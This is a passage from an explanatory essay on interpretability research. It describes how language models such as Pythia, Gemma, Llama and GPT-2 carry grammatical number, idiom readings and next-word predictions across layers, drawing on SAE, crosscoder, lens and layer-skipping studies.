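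The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped the value of one entry between the two prompts and measured how the model's preference for singular over plural verbs changed, averaged over 367 verb pairs such as "is" and "are". A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it made the preference match that of the other prompt.

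The table of starting vectors marks "dogs" as plural before any layer has run, because the word is plural in almost any context. Attention then carries this information from the noun to the last word of the prompt, both directly and through the word after the noun, such as "that". Different entries are active at the last word. Some raise the scores of plural verbs, but the more important effect is to suppress an entry that favours singular verbs by default.

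A single attention head in the sixth and last block carries 56% of the effect of one important plural-noun entry on the main plural-verb entry. The final block can therefore still use information at the noun's position about whether the noun is singular or plural, as the persistence prediction requires. But "plural noun" and "plural verb" are separate entries with separate directions, as expected when an attention head copies a feature through its matrices. The model therefore does not keep information about grammatical number in one fixed direction throughout.

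Nor is there a matching label for singular nouns. In most of the tests, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only entries that are high for plurals and low for singulars, which suggests that the models treat an unmarked noun as singular. The table gives the strength of the most influential entry in each model's starting vectors, for sentences like the one about the dogs:

| Model | Removing "plural" from a plural noun | Adding it to a singular noun |
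|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In the two smaller models, removing the mark worked better than adding it, but in Llama adding it worked better. The lack of singular entries is therefore the more consistent evidence for a default, though Llama had one exception.

Some entries also divide plural nouns by meaning. One of Pythia's responds most to people ("workers", "women"), another to objects ("lamps", "screws") and a third to art and religion ("poems", "churches"). These may not be separate features of the model, since SAEs can split one feature into several. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that some of their entries are duplicates of this kind. The two larger models each had one dominant plural entry.

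The prediction that entries in the residual stream don't disturb one another fails in sentences with two nouns. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, as in "sees". But Pythia copies a plural entry from a noun like "boys" onto all the words of the clause that follows it. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed that entry from the last word, the model's preference for a singular verb increased. This differs from the interference that superposition causes, because the singular and plural entries would conflict even if their directions were perpendicular, since the verb can agree with only one noun.

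The study also shows why researchers need to check an intervention against the model's normal behaviour. One entry strongly promoted plural verbs when added to the last word of a prompt. But in unaltered prompts of that type, the entry did not vary at all with whether the subject was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the subject.

### An idiom with two readings

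Idioms are a way to test the claim that meaning comes in later layers. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) studied 245 idioms that also make sense literally. For example, after the prompt "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words such as "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, and "angry" fits the literal one. They scored each reading of an idiom by adding up the probabilities of 20 likely next words they had selected for it. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 blocks, and three other models behaved similarly.

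Replacing one layer's update at the words of the idiom with that layer's average update over all the idioms tests whether the layer supplies the figurative reading. In the first four blocks, this replacement lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. For the attention layer of the second block, the changes were −0.30 and +0.16. From the fifth block on, it had almost no effect.

A model can retrieve the meaning of a whole phrase in its first few blocks, where the pipeline account places the processing of parts of speech. This makes sense if the model has memorised "kick the bucket" as a unit, much as neurons in early layers detect the phrase "social security". The rule that grammar comes before meaning doesn't cover meanings that a model can look up.

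The literal reading also persists. Oh and colleagues replaced vectors in the idiom sentence with vectors from paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so". Replacing the vector at "because" in the middle blocks with one from the figurative paraphrase raised the figurative score by up to 0.17. They then replaced the vectors at the idiom while leaving "because" unchanged, which isolates the information that passes directly from the idiom to later words. Vectors from the figurative paraphrase lowered the literal score by up to 0.25, while vectors from the literal paraphrase lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. So the figurative reading reaches the end of the sentence mostly through "because", while the literal reading comes mostly straight from the idiom.

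This supports the idea that meaning persists across layers, but the model keeps two incompatible readings of the phrase, at different strengths and partly at different words, rather than a single label. Later layers can also change the balance between the readings. After a sentence that favours the literal reading, the second block still retrieved the figurative one, and attention layers in blocks 4 to 8 then shifted the prediction back towards the literal reading.

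Oh and colleagues' claim that the early layers actively suppress the literal reading is less certain. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that makes "old" more likely tends to make "angry" less likely. Replacing an update with an average can also put a model in a state that never occurs with real text.

### Features that change direction

Number and idioms are single cases. To follow many features at once, researchers train one dictionary on several layers. In a crosscoder, each entry has one value for the whole stack of layers but a separate direction in each. If hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, the values and the reconstructions are

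f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ hₗ + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗ f + cₗ

The matrices Eₗ read from the layers, and column i of Dₗ is the direction of entry i at layer l. As Barez and colleagues point out, sharing entries across layers removes the duplicates that arise when separate dictionaries each contain their own copy of a feature. We can also check whether an entry's directions at different layers point the same way.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most entries were strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it, often gradually, and many remained substantial in most layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even across layers where the entry stayed strong. A few entries lasted through the whole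 model while their directions changed quickly.

The group also compared the stream just before an MLP layer with the layer's output. The entries fell into three clear groups: those present only before the layer, only in its output, or in both. Each shared entry's direction before the layer was only weakly similar to its direction in the output. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers pass on many features without changing their values but write them along new directions. They present all these results as preliminary.

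Drift of this kind counts against the prediction of a fixed direction, but it doesn't show that the original component has been erased. Suppose a feature has direction (1, 0), and a later layer adds (0, 2) whenever the feature is active. The total becomes (1, 2), whose cosine with the original direction is only 0.45. The first entry is still 1, so a probe fitted at the earlier layer would work as before if nothing else interfered. If the later layer instead added (−1, 2), the total would be (0, 2) and the probe would no longer detect the feature. A crosscoder would show a rotated direction in both cases, so distinguishing them requires applying the earlier layer's probe to the later layer.

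A simpler design uses one ordinary SAE for all layers, so an entry has to keep the same direction at every layer. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that such an SAE reconstructs activations about as well as separate SAEs for each layer, and that over a large sample of tokens most entries are active at more than one layer. This shows that layers share directions, but not that a feature persists across layers on a given token, because an entry might be active at layer 3 for one word and only at layer 10 for another.

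Directions may move while a feature is still forming and settle afterwards. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes this pattern for 17 concepts in 29 models. In each model, the study located the range of layers over which a concept forms and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of that range. The directions had usually turned a long way. But the size of the turn depends on how the layers are divided, since a concept has less room to turn in a short range, and the paper acknowledges that other settings would change the average. Lindsey and colleagues also saw drift in features that were already strong, so directions don't always settle.

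### From the current word to the next one

Training shapes the vectors in a GPT-style model to predict the next word, whereas the tagging picture treats each vector as a growing description of the current word. In "The keys on the table", the final vector at "table" has to give "are" a high score, and a complete description of a table would not help. What the layers write at "table" can affect the model's output only through the prediction at that position or through attention layers that copy it to later positions. Anything written after the last attention layer can affect only the prediction at "table".

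Lee and Trott describe a Brown University experiment that shows the change within one vector. The researchers asked a 24-layer version of GPT-2 for the capital of Poland and converted the vector after each layer into a best guess at the next word. The guesses looked random for 15 layers, then became "Poland", and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 20, where the MLP had added a vector that turns countries into their capitals. The same vector turned "China" into "Beijing".

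In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) looked for such changes on ordinary text in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They compared two ways of reading a prediction from an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the layer's vector h. A trained lens first replaces h with h + Ah + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fitted for that layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one.

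They divide the models into three phases based on how A changes between neighbouring layers. In the first phase, which takes up about 20% of the layers, the trained lens ranks the model's final prediction first at 20% of positions, rising later to 35%. In the second phase, which takes up 59% of the layers, this share rises to about 56%. The logit lens almost never finds the final prediction in the first phase and finds it at no more than about 10% of positions in the second. In the last phase, its success rate reaches 30% to 50%, and the layer updates become up to ten times as long and concentrate on fewer directions. The extra layers in deeper models mainly lengthen the middle phase.

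A trained lens can succeed at layer 1 before the model has computed its answer, because even the starting vectors reflect which words tend to follow which. Lombardo and colleagues take the gap between the two lenses as a sign that candidates are hidden in superposition, but a simple change of direction between the middle and the end of the model would produce the same gap, whether or not there are more features than dimensions. Their evidence for what each phase does is correlational, as they acknowledge, but it does show that the late layers rewrite information in the form that the output matrix needs.

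Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half, but it had little effect on what the layers after it computed. They then skipped layers only at earlier words and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later words, except for a few layers near the very top. Late layers therefore mostly refine the prediction at their own position.

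In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues also replaced the whole vector at one word with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, the words of the question mattered until about the middle of the model and very little after that. A probe might still find information at those words in the upper half, but the model largely no longer used it. Pythia 70M still uses the subject's grammatical number in its last block, perhaps because it has only six blocks.

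BERT is a poor guide on this point because it is trained to fill in a missing word at that word's own position, using the text on both sides. This training favors representing the current word in the top layers more than next-word prediction does.

### Many notes in one vector

Superposition would explain how a vector can contain so many notes. A character in a story may have dozens of properties at once, and a model needs directions for all the properties that any character might have. But tagging doesn't require superposition if there are few enough kinds of notes for each to have its own perpendicular direction.

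Superposition is also a reason for features not to be permanent. Interference grows with the number of active features, so if each layer added a few and none ever faded, the vector would become harder to read with depth. Erasing features, or letting them shrink relative to newer ones, keeps the number of strong features down. This doesn't establish that models erase features for this reason.

The notes can also vary in strength. Both readings of an idiom, for example, can be present together at different strengths. A direction can also represent something outside the usual grammatical categories, such as whether a name has occurred before. Lee and Trott describe a study of how GPT-2 continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Two attention heads mark the second "John" as a repetition, four more use that mark to stop the model from copying his name, and three others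 copy "Mary". The mark is as real as any note in the report on Pythia, because later layers use it and the prediction depends on it, but a linguist looking for subjects and objects would not have thought to probe for it.

The note that "his" refers to John is harder to fit into a list of fixed features because it links two words. If "refers to John" had its own direction, every other possible name would need one too. A model could instead copy information about John to the position of "his", just as it can copy the grammatical number of "keys" to "table". The vector at "his" would then contain "male" and "main character" along new directions, without having to represent explicitly that the two words refer to the same person.
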